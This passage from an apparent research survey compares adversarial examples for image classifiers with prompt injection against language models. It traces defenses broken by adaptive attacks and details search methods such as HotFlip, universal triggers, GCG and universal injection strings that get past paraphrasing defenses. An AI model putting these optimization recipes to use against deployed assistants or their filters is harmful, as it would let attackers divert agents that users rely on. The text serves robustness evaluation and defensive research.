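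A classifier can pick out planted text even if the model represents that text as the user's, because it doesn't need to identify the speaker. The software gives the model only data between the two recordings, so any new task must have come from the data. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses another internal signal, the model's attention (how strongly each word of its response draws on each word of the input), to locate the injected words and delete them.

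Neither method explains what the model is computing. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their signal reflects the meaning of the task or the structure of the text. They also tested only two adaptive attacks, both written by hand, so the high scores don't show how the classifier would perform against attacks optimized to defeat it.

### Strings that look like gibberish

Search programs such as GCG produce injections that resemble both the image attacks and the planted email. Abdelnabi and colleagues divide an injection into a payload, which is the instruction itself, and a trigger, which gets the model to follow it. An attacker can leave the payload readable and use a program to optimize the trigger. The resulting trigger looks like gibberish to a person, much like the noise added to the panda, but it affects the model as a convincing instruction would.

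Ye and colleagues found a cue that such a program might exploit. In one model's format, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "The" with and without a leading space, and only the one without the space strongly raised the "reasoning" score. This cue fits Ilyas's description of a brittle feature because it is useful in training, easy for people to miss and trivial for an attacker to change. Ye and colleagues tested only readable text, so it is still a guess that gibberish triggers work by shifting the role the model perceives.

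### Would one cure work for both?

The two errors have different causes. A classifier that responded only to what people can see would label the altered panda correctly, but an agent with the same restriction would still be vulnerable to the planted email, because a person can read the command too. The agent could ignore commands in the email if it always knew who had written each sentence. That kind of knowledge wouldn't help the classifier, since knowing where a picture came from doesn't reveal which animal is in it.

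Some defenses show this split. Chen and colleagues note that a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, easily catches unreadable strings. Such a filter has little evidence to use when the attacker writes a normal sentence.

Adversarial training is a counterexample. Researchers developed it for images, and Chen and colleagues found that it also makes injections succeed less often, including injections delivered through images, which they hadn't trained the model to resist. But adversarial training requires only strong attacks and the right response to each, not a diagnosis of why the model errs, so its success on both problems doesn't show that they have the same cause.

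The best reply to this distinction is that both failures involve a boundary the model learned from examples. Nobody programs a network with a rule for recognizing gibbons, or a language model with a rule for recognizing which text comes from its user. An optimizer can search for inputs on the wrong side of either boundary without an explanation of why they fall there. Ye and colleagues expect attackers to do this with models that learn to reject suspicious text, by trying variations until one passes.

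The two boundaries also seem to go wrong in training for a similar reason. In ordinary conversations, the user tag and the user's style always appear together, so a model can learn to rely on style without making mistakes. Image networks can likewise rely on brittle features because those features predict the label. In both cases, the attacker manipulates a cue that was reliable in training.

This reply seems right about defenses that teach a model to recognize known attacks. Such a model may reject thousands of familiar injections and still follow a new one, just as many image defenses failed against new attacks. Ye and colleagues add that if a model learns to distrust anything resembling reasoning and can't identify its source, it must also distrust its own reasoning.

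The similarity is weaker for a defense that gets the model to rely on the tags. A brittle image feature contains real information about the class, so a network that stops using it may lose accuracy on normal pictures. But when the tags are correct, style adds no information about a text's source, so in principle the model could ignore style at no loss when deciding whom to obey. Current models may be far from doing so. When Ye and colleagues inserted genuine system tags into a text, the tags did not change the "system" score, which fell steadily the further a token was from the start.

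## How defenses for image classifiers fared

Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defenses for image classifiers and broke nearly all of them. In most cases the designers had reported good results from their own tests. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks generated against its current version, held up in these studies, but it takes a lot of computation and protects only against the kind of attack used in training.

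### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this history are versions of PGD, the method with which Mądry and colleagues searched the norm ball. It builds up the change δ to an image x over several steps:

δₜ = Proj_S ( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ L(θ, x + δₜ₋₁, y)) )

The attacker starts from a random change δ₀ inside the perturbation set S. Each step applies the fast gradient sign method to the altered image with step size α, and Proj_S then brings the resulting change back inside S. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) train with ten steps of 2 brightness levels each and a limit of 8 on the total change.

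Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 and may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the loss rises with brightness there, the first step raises it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. By the third step the other pixels have changed too, so the gradient may now point the other way, which would lower the value to 126. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it can't make such corrections.

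PGD needs a gradient that points somewhere useful. Several defenses seemed strong because they spoiled the gradient while leaving the network's errors in place.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make networks classify altered images correctly, so several teams tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them.

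One team defended a network that classifies handwritten digits by adding an extra class, "adversarial". When Carlini and Wagner attacked the original network and ran the resulting images through the defended one, it detected 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended network, and it succeeded every time, though the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

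Another team used a separate network as the detector, which caught about 98% of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one function with N ordinary classes and one extra:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F holds the classifier's scores, and Z_D is the detector's score. When the detector flags an image, Z_D is positive and the extra class gets the highest score. An attack that makes G choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both networks, and a standard attack program could find such images every time. The exact form of G mattered, because if the combined score varies over several orders of magnitude, the search gets stuck and the detector looks much better than it is.

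Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Some designers had tested with weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, and some had tested only on handwritten digits. On the color photographs of CIFAR-10, the two detectors described above had to reject 40% of normal images to catch 70% of the attacks.

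### Gradients that led nowhere

A year later the standard of testing had risen. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed high robustness against adaptive attackers who could read the network's weights. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for designs that leave the attacker without a useful gradient.

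Some defenses put a step g in front of the classifier f, for instance to remove noise, and chose a g that has no usable derivative. But g is supposed to leave a normal picture almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can run g as usual to get the classifier's output and leave it out when computing the gradient:

∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f(x), evaluated at the point g(x)

This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough. Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

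Other defenses changed the image at random before classifying it, so that each gradient was right for only one random draw t. The attacker's answer is to average over many draws at every step, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

The last group of defenses ran an optimization loop on each image before classifying it. The loop acts like an extremely deep network, so its gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker therefore writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searches over z instead of x.

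Athalye and colleagues used these methods to cut the accuracy of six of the seven defenses to between 0% and 9%. They only partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The designers of all seven had tested them with strong iterative attacks, but those attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, and the designers mistook the failure for robustness.

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that should make a tester suspicious. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, although the first kind should be weaker in each case. Random guessing may find errors that PGD missed. Allowing larger changes to the image may not raise the success rate. An attack without any limit may fail, although it should always succeed because the attacker can replace the whole image. These checks are still useful. *Busting the Paper Ballot*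 (2025) applied several standard attacks to networks that read ballots and found that one network kept 16% accuracy even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. The correct figure is zero, so the attack was at fault.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

In the third study, published in 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The designers knew the earlier history and had already tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found better ones.

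This result is more uncomfortable than the previous two, because a tester can avoid weak attacks and check for bad gradients but has no checklist for showing that an adaptive attack is the best one available. Designers also have little reason to look for a stronger attack once their own has failed. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while the defender has to show that none exists.

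### What survived

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not obfuscate gradients, and both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. Its designers had claimed no more than that, and they had already run every check on the list.

Adversarial training approximated the inner maximum of the min-max formula by running PGD against the current network for each batch of images. It then adjusted the weights to classify the altered images correctly. When the network learned to resist one set of changes, the next round of PGD searched for others.

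Shortcuts did much worse. The other surviving defense trained on strong attacks made against an earlier network, and on only one-step attacks against the network being trained. It kept 15% accuracy, although the limit on the attacker was half as large. A network trained only on one-step attacks can lose all its robustness while seeming to train well. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), such a network classified 84.89% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under a strong attack with a limit of 8 levels. With a limit of 4 levels, the same method still gave 61.58%, so the collapse is easy to miss in a mild test.

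Running PGD at every training step takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Robust networks also need more data. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained one of their networks on 300 million synthetic images.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The robust models averaged 87.5% on normal images, 12 points below the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, and it shrinks to 7.6 points when the robust models are compared with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the same comparison gives a gap of 17.5 points.

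Adversarial training protects against little beyond the attacks used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on images with a limit on the change to each pixel value gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models under three norms, or measures of the size of a change, and found worst-case failures that the usual single-norm test misses. Gilmer had shown the same limitation years earlier with a line drawn across a digit.

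### A common test

Nobody could compare two defenses while each team chose its own attacks. If one paper reported 60% accuracy under attack and another reported 50%, the difference might have come from a better network or a weaker attack.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and a third looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The fourth doesn't use gradients, so it can break networks whose only defense is hidden gradients. AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so testers can't weaken it by choosing them badly.

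The paper's results for one randomized network show why combining attacks helps. With a limit of 4 brightness levels, the network kept 49.1%, 52.6%, 78.9% and 89.3% accuracy under the four attacks separately, and 48.0% under all of them together. A designer who ran only the gradient-free attack could have reported 89%. Even a long run of PGD can overestimate robustness. One method in *Catastrophic Overfitting* scored 51.3% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

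The leaderboard RobustBench applies AutoAttack to many published models with the same images and limit. It lists each model's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. In an early version from late 2020, Mądry's network scored 44.04%, only three points less than Athalye and colleagues had measured. Four defenses from 2019 and 2020, two of which had appeared at major conferences, scored between 0% and 1.35%.

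The RobustBench leaderboard can use one standard attack, AutoAttack, only because it restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Its maintainers worry that designers will tune their defenses to AutoAttack, so *RobustBench*, the paper on the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on any entry.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a limit of 8 levels is unrealistically large, because AutoAttack then alters images so much that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, which would stop most attacks in practice. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors. Two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had caught about 98% of the attacks on handwritten digits that weren't designed to evade them, so this objection needs to be tested with attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

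### Three quarters of the images

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly since 2020.

| Model | Normal images | Under attack (8 of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on the 2020 leaderboard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, April 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, June 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

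The highest accuracy under attack in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison was still 75.28%, so the most robust model got about a quarter of attacked images wrong. On normal images, it made about thirteen times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model, which got 99.5% right.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) started from the 73.71% network and added an operation that replaces values inside the network with their average whenever they are close to it. The operation's gradient is zero in that region, so they added it only after training. Such an operation can mislead a gradient attack, which makes the extra 1.6 points less certain than the original 73.71%.

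*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims a higher figure, 76.63% ± 0.76 points, for a randomized network that never trained on attacks. The test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for randomized defenses. But the network's designers ran this evaluation themselves, and randomized defenses without adversarial training have a poor record. The 75.28% figure seems safer until outsiders have attacked the new network.

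Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. This version of the formula assumes that synthetic images are as good as real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, the predicted limit is near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

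The team then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify them. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%.

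A change of 8 brightness levels can sometimes turn a cat into a dog, at least in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the assumption that the label stays the same within that range is only roughly true. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on three judges from the same team. But even if they are right, invalid images account for less than a third of the network's errors, and people still do far better than the network on the rest.

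### Which lessons need the norm ball

Nasr and colleagues, among other researchers, apply several conclusions from this history to language models. These conclusions can be stated as claims that an experiment could refute.

The broadest claim is that a defense which stops a fixed list of attacks will do much worse against attacks designed to break it. A defense would refute this if attacks on it still rarely succeeded after skilled outsiders, with full knowledge of it and plenty of time, had tried to break it. The claim does not depend on the norm ball, and the results for the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested fit it well.

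A related claim is that a detector adds little, because an attacker can search for an input that passes the detector and fools the model. This argument doesn't depend on limiting the attacker to small changes to the input, but the ease of the search might. Carlini and Wagner had to change images only slightly more to evade a detector as well, because they could follow gradients through both networks. With text, a tester would have to count how many more attempts an attacker needs when a detector is present, and the number could be large.

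Nasr and colleagues also conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, while training on attacks optimized against the model as it learns works for the kind of attack used. Researchers could test this for prompt injection by training one copy of a model each way and attacking both with methods neither has seen. Training on fixed attacks should fail for any kind of input. The success of training on optimized attacks depends heavily on the norm ball, the bounded set of changes an attacker can make to an image, because PGD can find nearly the worst change in that set with little enough compute to run at every training step. A model trained with a weaker search over text does not learn to resist some attacks.

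How much adversarial training lowers normal accuracy on text is an open question. Researchers can measure this by giving an agent the same harmless tasks before and after training. The 90% ceiling for image classifiers is not evidence of a similar limit for prompt injection, because it comes from attacks that stay within the allowed pixel changes but still change what the picture shows.

One of Athalye's checks also fails to carry over to prompt injection. If an attacker can change an image without limit, the attack must succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with one of a different animal. If it fails, the attack itself is broken. But an attacker who controls every word of an email may still fail, because a model that never follows instructions in emails would resist every attack. This is good for defenders in principle, but it means a failed attack with no limits no longer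 shows that the attack is broken.

AutoAttack depends more than anything else discussed here on the norm ball, the fixed set of changes an attacker may make to an image. It also needs a search that works on most models without adjustment and a correct answer that does not change. Prompt injection fully meets none of these conditions, so its testers have to rely mostly on adaptive attacks, which the maintainers of RobustBench describe as very time-consuming and impossible to standardize.

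## Attacks on text models before chatbots

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers adapted attacks on image classifiers to text models. These models classified reviews, answered questions about a passage or continued a piece of writing. They did not follow instructions, but the attacks already shared several features with prompt injection.

### A misleading sentence at the end of a passage

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models that answer questions from SQuAD, a common reading comprehension test at the time. SQuAD has over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the model has to find the phrase in the paragraph that answers each question. Jia and Liang couldn't copy the tiny changes used on images, because changing one word of a paragraph may change the right answer. Instead, they added a sentence to the end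 of the paragraph and left the question alone. A prompt injection has the same layout, with the question as the trusted command and the paragraph as the untrusted data.

Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence from the question. One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", took the fake answer "Central Park" from a fixed list, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that answered the real question. The attacker tried up to five of the remaining sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one.

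Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for sharing words with the correct answer. Across sixteen published models, AddSent cut the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4. A single approved sentence, picked at random without querying the model, cut it to about 47. In 96.6% of the new errors on the four models they studied most closely, the model answered with a phrase from the added sentence.

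Another method, AddAny, did not have to produce grammatical text. It started with ten random words and repeatedly replaced them with whichever common word or word from the question lowered the model's score most. It needed the model's probabilities and could take thousands of queries per question, but it cut the average score of those four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with one random sentence. It fell to 79.5 under AddSent, partly because people make occasional mistakes anyway and the attacker kept the worst of several results.

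The image classifier changed its answer about the panda when nothing relevant had changed. The reading models made the opposite mistake by missing a relevant difference, treating a statement about NBC as though it were about ABC.

Jia and Liang then trained a model on paragraphs with added sentences of this kind. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the model scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for one without the extra training. The model with the extra training had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject certain names. Image classifiers trained on a fixed attack had likewise failed against slight variations of it.

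### Estimating the effect of one swap

AddAny was slow because it ran the model on every word it considered. Using gradients is faster, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already tried this on movie reviews in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). They made a classifier get every review wrong by replacing about 9 words in an average review of 71 words. But the classifier had been trained on these reviews, and nothing in the algorithm stopped the new words from changing a review's meaning.

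Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, gave a simple formula for choosing a swap. They represented each position in a text as a list with one entry for every possible token, where the current token has a 1 and all the others have a 0. Swapping token a for token b moves the 1 from a's entry to b's, so the change in the loss J is roughly:

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Many models first convert each token into an embedding. If e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient of the loss at that position, the same estimate becomes:

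ΔJ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the two-token review "good film" as positive, and an attacker considers replacing either token with "odd".

| Position | Current embedding | Embedding of "odd" | Difference | Gradient g | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "good" | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (−2.0, 0.5) | 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| 2, "film" | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.12 + 0.03 = −0.09 |

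The attacker should replace "good". The real increase may be quite different from the estimated 1.4, since gradients predict the effect of whole-token changes poorly. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search to follow several promising sequences of swaps at once.

One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the effect of every possible character swap. Testing each swap directly would take almost 14,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

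Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that processed news articles character by character. In one case, changing one letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label for a report about Soweto from world news to science and technology. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, the attack made the classifier misclassify more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence. People classified the altered articles almost as well as the originals.

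The estimate was also fast enough to compute for use in adversarial training, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The error rate on normal articles fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Robust image classifiers, by contrast, usually lose accuracy on normal pictures. The protection was weak, mainly because the training attack made all its swaps at once, while the test attack used the stronger beam search.

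Attacks that replaced whole words were harder because a new word can change the meaning of the text. In the invented example, "odd film" may no longer be a positive review, so the classifier could be right to change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two such replacements, they fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labeled correctly. Prompt injection has no such limits, so this low success rate gives little reason to expect that prompt injection will also rarely succeed.

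### One phrase for every input

HotFlip computes new changes for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for one short phrase, a trigger, that would cause a chosen error when added to any text:

minimize over t: E [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here t is the trigger, x is a text from the dataset, and f(t; x) is the model's output when it reads the two together. The attacker wants the output ỹ, so a low loss L now means success. The search works as follows:

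1. Fill the trigger with a dummy word, such as "the" three times, and put it in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
3. Estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary with the swap formula, and shortlist perhaps 20 for each position.
4. Run the model with the shortlisted words and keep the best trigger, or the best few.
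5. Repeat with new batches, then test the trigger on texts that played no part in the search.

Averaging over the batch favors words that work on many texts.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. They excluded words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. Adding a nonsensical three-word trigger still cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

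They also attacked models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first fell from 89.46% to 0.15%. The accuracy of a model they hadn't used in the search fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. It is debatable whether the correct label stays the same after this change, but the drop seems to come mainly from the training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. "Nobody" resembles the brittle image features that Ilyas and colleagues described, except that people can see it.

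For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question and optimized the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer. They ran the search on BiDAF, a fairly simple reading model. The table gives success rates per question, in percent, on BiDAF and three other models.

| Question | BiDAF, false answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet, full trigger | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, full trigger | Character-based BiDAF, full trigger |
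|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, which comes from a shortened trigger tested on the ELMo version.

The triggers exploited models' tendency to match answers to question types. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its first word, such as "who?", the attack on BiDAF succeeded at least 96% of the time. When they replaced the false answer but kept the words around it, the attack still succeeded between 41% and 49% of the time. The surrounding words could therefore serve as a template for different payloads, as the optimized part of a prompt injection can.

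The last target was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which continued whatever text it received. Because the continuation depended on the user's words, an attacker couldn't expect one exact output from every input. Wallace and colleagues instead optimized a six-token trigger to make a set of racist sentences more likely. With the trigger, 63 of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement. A control prompt containing only the trigger's word for an ethnic group produced such statements in 2% of samples.

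### How far the triggers transferred

The GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version of the model three times as large, where 58% of samples were explicitly racist. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reported that the same trigger worked unchanged on OPT-350M, another developer's model.

On SQuAD, the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. QANet gave the attacker's answer to 20.8% of "when" questions with the full trigger and to 19.2% with only the false date, so the optimized words contributed almost nothing on that model. Wallace and colleagues improved transfer on most question types by searching against two copies of BiDAF at once.

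In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), a later study of chat models, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested 13 open models with triggers meant to produce unsafe answers and found that the triggers transferred inconsistently between models.

Most of these triggers were gibberish, which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes as easy to catch with simple rules. But attackers could also search for fluent phrases. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people.

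### The same search for useful prompts

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used almost the same search to get correct answers. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a missing word. Given a person's name and a blank, for example, the model had to supply the instrument that the person plays. The search looked for a few extra tokens that made the right word more likely across many such examples. At each step it shortlisted the k tokens w with the highest values of:

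e_w · ∇ log p(y | prompt)

Here y is the correct answer and e_w is the embedding of w. The formula leaves out the current token's embedding because subtracting it would lower every candidate's score by the same amount.

On a test of factual knowledge, BERT got 43.3% of the answers right with AutoPrompt's best prompts, 34.1% with the best earlier method that used a single prompt per type of fact, and 31.1% with handwritten prompts. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of movie reviews correctly with an AutoPrompt prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one. Many of the best prompts were ungrammatical, though some contained words related to the task. A prompt that looks meaningless to people can therefore draw on real knowledge in a model rather than just confuse it.

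The search needed labeled examples and was sometimes brittle. On a few tasks, neither automatic nor handwritten prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues treat a prompt's score as a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model, since a better prompt might retrieve more of it. An attack's success rate is likewise a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested ARCA, a stronger relative of the trigger search, on GPT-2 and on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. ARCA could change up to 30 tokens. It got GPT-2 to produce chosen toxic words in 67% to 84% of cases, depending on where the tokens went, but succeeded in only 6% to 8% of cases on Vicuna.

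*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested whether the ARCA attack was too weak, using GPT-2 test cases for which a brute-force search had already found a solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, and only 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. The paper also attacked chat models that accept images, including two built on Vicuna, by running PGD on the pixels. With no tight limit on the changes, this attack succeeded every time. Vicuna's apparent robustness to text attacks was therefore weak evidence that a better search would fail. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, which builds on the trigger search and broke aligned chat models much more reliably.

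### From distraction to instruction

*DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts the work on triggers and AutoPrompt as early research on prompt injection. This is reasonable given the search method, and in the SQuAD attacks the attacker's position is also the same. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who edits a web page so that a search engine or home assistant gives a vulgar answer. This attacker controls only the data, and one phrase may work on many questions and even on unfamiliar models. But Ren and colleagues also write that the 2019 triggers made models ignore safety constraints, although GPT-2 had no such constraints.

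These attacks didn't rely on the model following instructions. A SQuAD model could only select a phrase from the passage, so the worst outcome was a wrong answer. GPT-2 could write offensive text but had no tools for sending email or moving money.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, repeated Jia and Liang's test on models that do follow instructions. They used SQuAD and three similar datasets, but the text they added to each passage was a second question, which the passage also answered. They then measured accuracy on the user's question (A) and on the planted one (A′), and computed:

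A / (A + A′)

A value near 1 means the model mostly answered its user, and a value near 0 means it mostly answered the attacker. These models could fail by correctly answering the attacker's question, whereas Jia and Liang's models had failed by giving wrong answers.

The system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the search results. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 were much more robust than six open models, but neither size nor skill at following instructions reliably predicted robustness. Zephyr-7B, for example, scored highest among the small models on a standard test of instruction following but was the least robust of all eight models to planted questions. An attacker could divert it by adding an ordinary question to the end of the passage, without computing gradients or searching for an adversarial string.

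## Injections found by automated search

Plain requests, such as the question that Li and colleagues added to a passage, now rarely work on commercial agents. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) planted direct instructions in AgentDojo, and four commercial models carried them out in only 0.5% to 4% of cases. An attacker can use a program to search for wording that works better.

Nasr and colleagues describe automated search programs as running a single loop. The program proposes texts, scores them on the target, and uses the best ones to guide its next proposals. The proposals can come from gradients, from a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, or from a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

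### Gradient search

Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) in 2023 as a jailbreak. It needs white-box access. The attacker supplies a request, a starting string of perhaps 20 tokens, and a target sentence with which the model should begin its answer, such as "Sure, I can help". The loss is low when the model finds that sentence likely:

J = −log P(target sentence | input containing the string)

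Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of J at every position in the string.
2. Use the token-swap estimate from HotFlip to shortlist the most promising replacements for each position.
3. Draw several hundred single swaps at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each resulting string and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The search uses the gradient only to narrow the candidates, then chooses among them based on the results of trial runs. These runs account for most of the computation in the published setup, which uses 500 steps of 512 queries each for a 20-token suffix.

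A jailbreaker writes the whole request, but someone planting an injection usually doesn't know what the user will ask. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, therefore searched for one string S that works across many user instructions Iₙ and texts Dₘ:

minimize over S: Σₙ Σₘ J(Iₙ ⊕ Dₘ ⊕ S)

They also added momentum, which mixes the gradients of earlier steps into the current one:

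Gₜ = ∇J + δ · Gₜ₋₁

With δ set to 1, old gradients count as much as new ones, so the search depends less on the gradient from any single step.

Liu and colleagues optimized a string of 150 tokens on five examples, using 1,000 steps and 256 candidates per step. If every candidate ran on all five examples, the search ran the target model, Llama-2-7b-chat, about 1.3 million times. They tested the attack on 1,400 samples from seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. It made the model give a fixed response regardless of the user's request in 81% of cases. The attack succeeded less often at harder goals, with rates of 37% for a fixed message followed by an answer to the user and 39% for an answer that blends in the attacker's content.

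Three handwritten attacks never succeeded. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' malicious goals, such as sending users to a fraudulent website, whereas earlier tests had only asked models to do a different, harmless task. The string their search found therefore probably also had to work partly as a jailbreak.

Some defenses change the text before the model reads it, for instance by paraphrasing it or splitting its tokens. Liu and colleagues attacked these defenses using expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over many altered versions of the injected string. Athalye and colleagues had used the same method against randomized image defenses. Five simple defenses cut the attack's success by 32% without this averaging, but with it the attack reached 85% of its undefended level.

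*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) uses gradient search to find delimiters that, when placed around a payload, get the model to execute it. The payload itself stays readable, and an attacker can in principle reuse the delimiters with other payloads.

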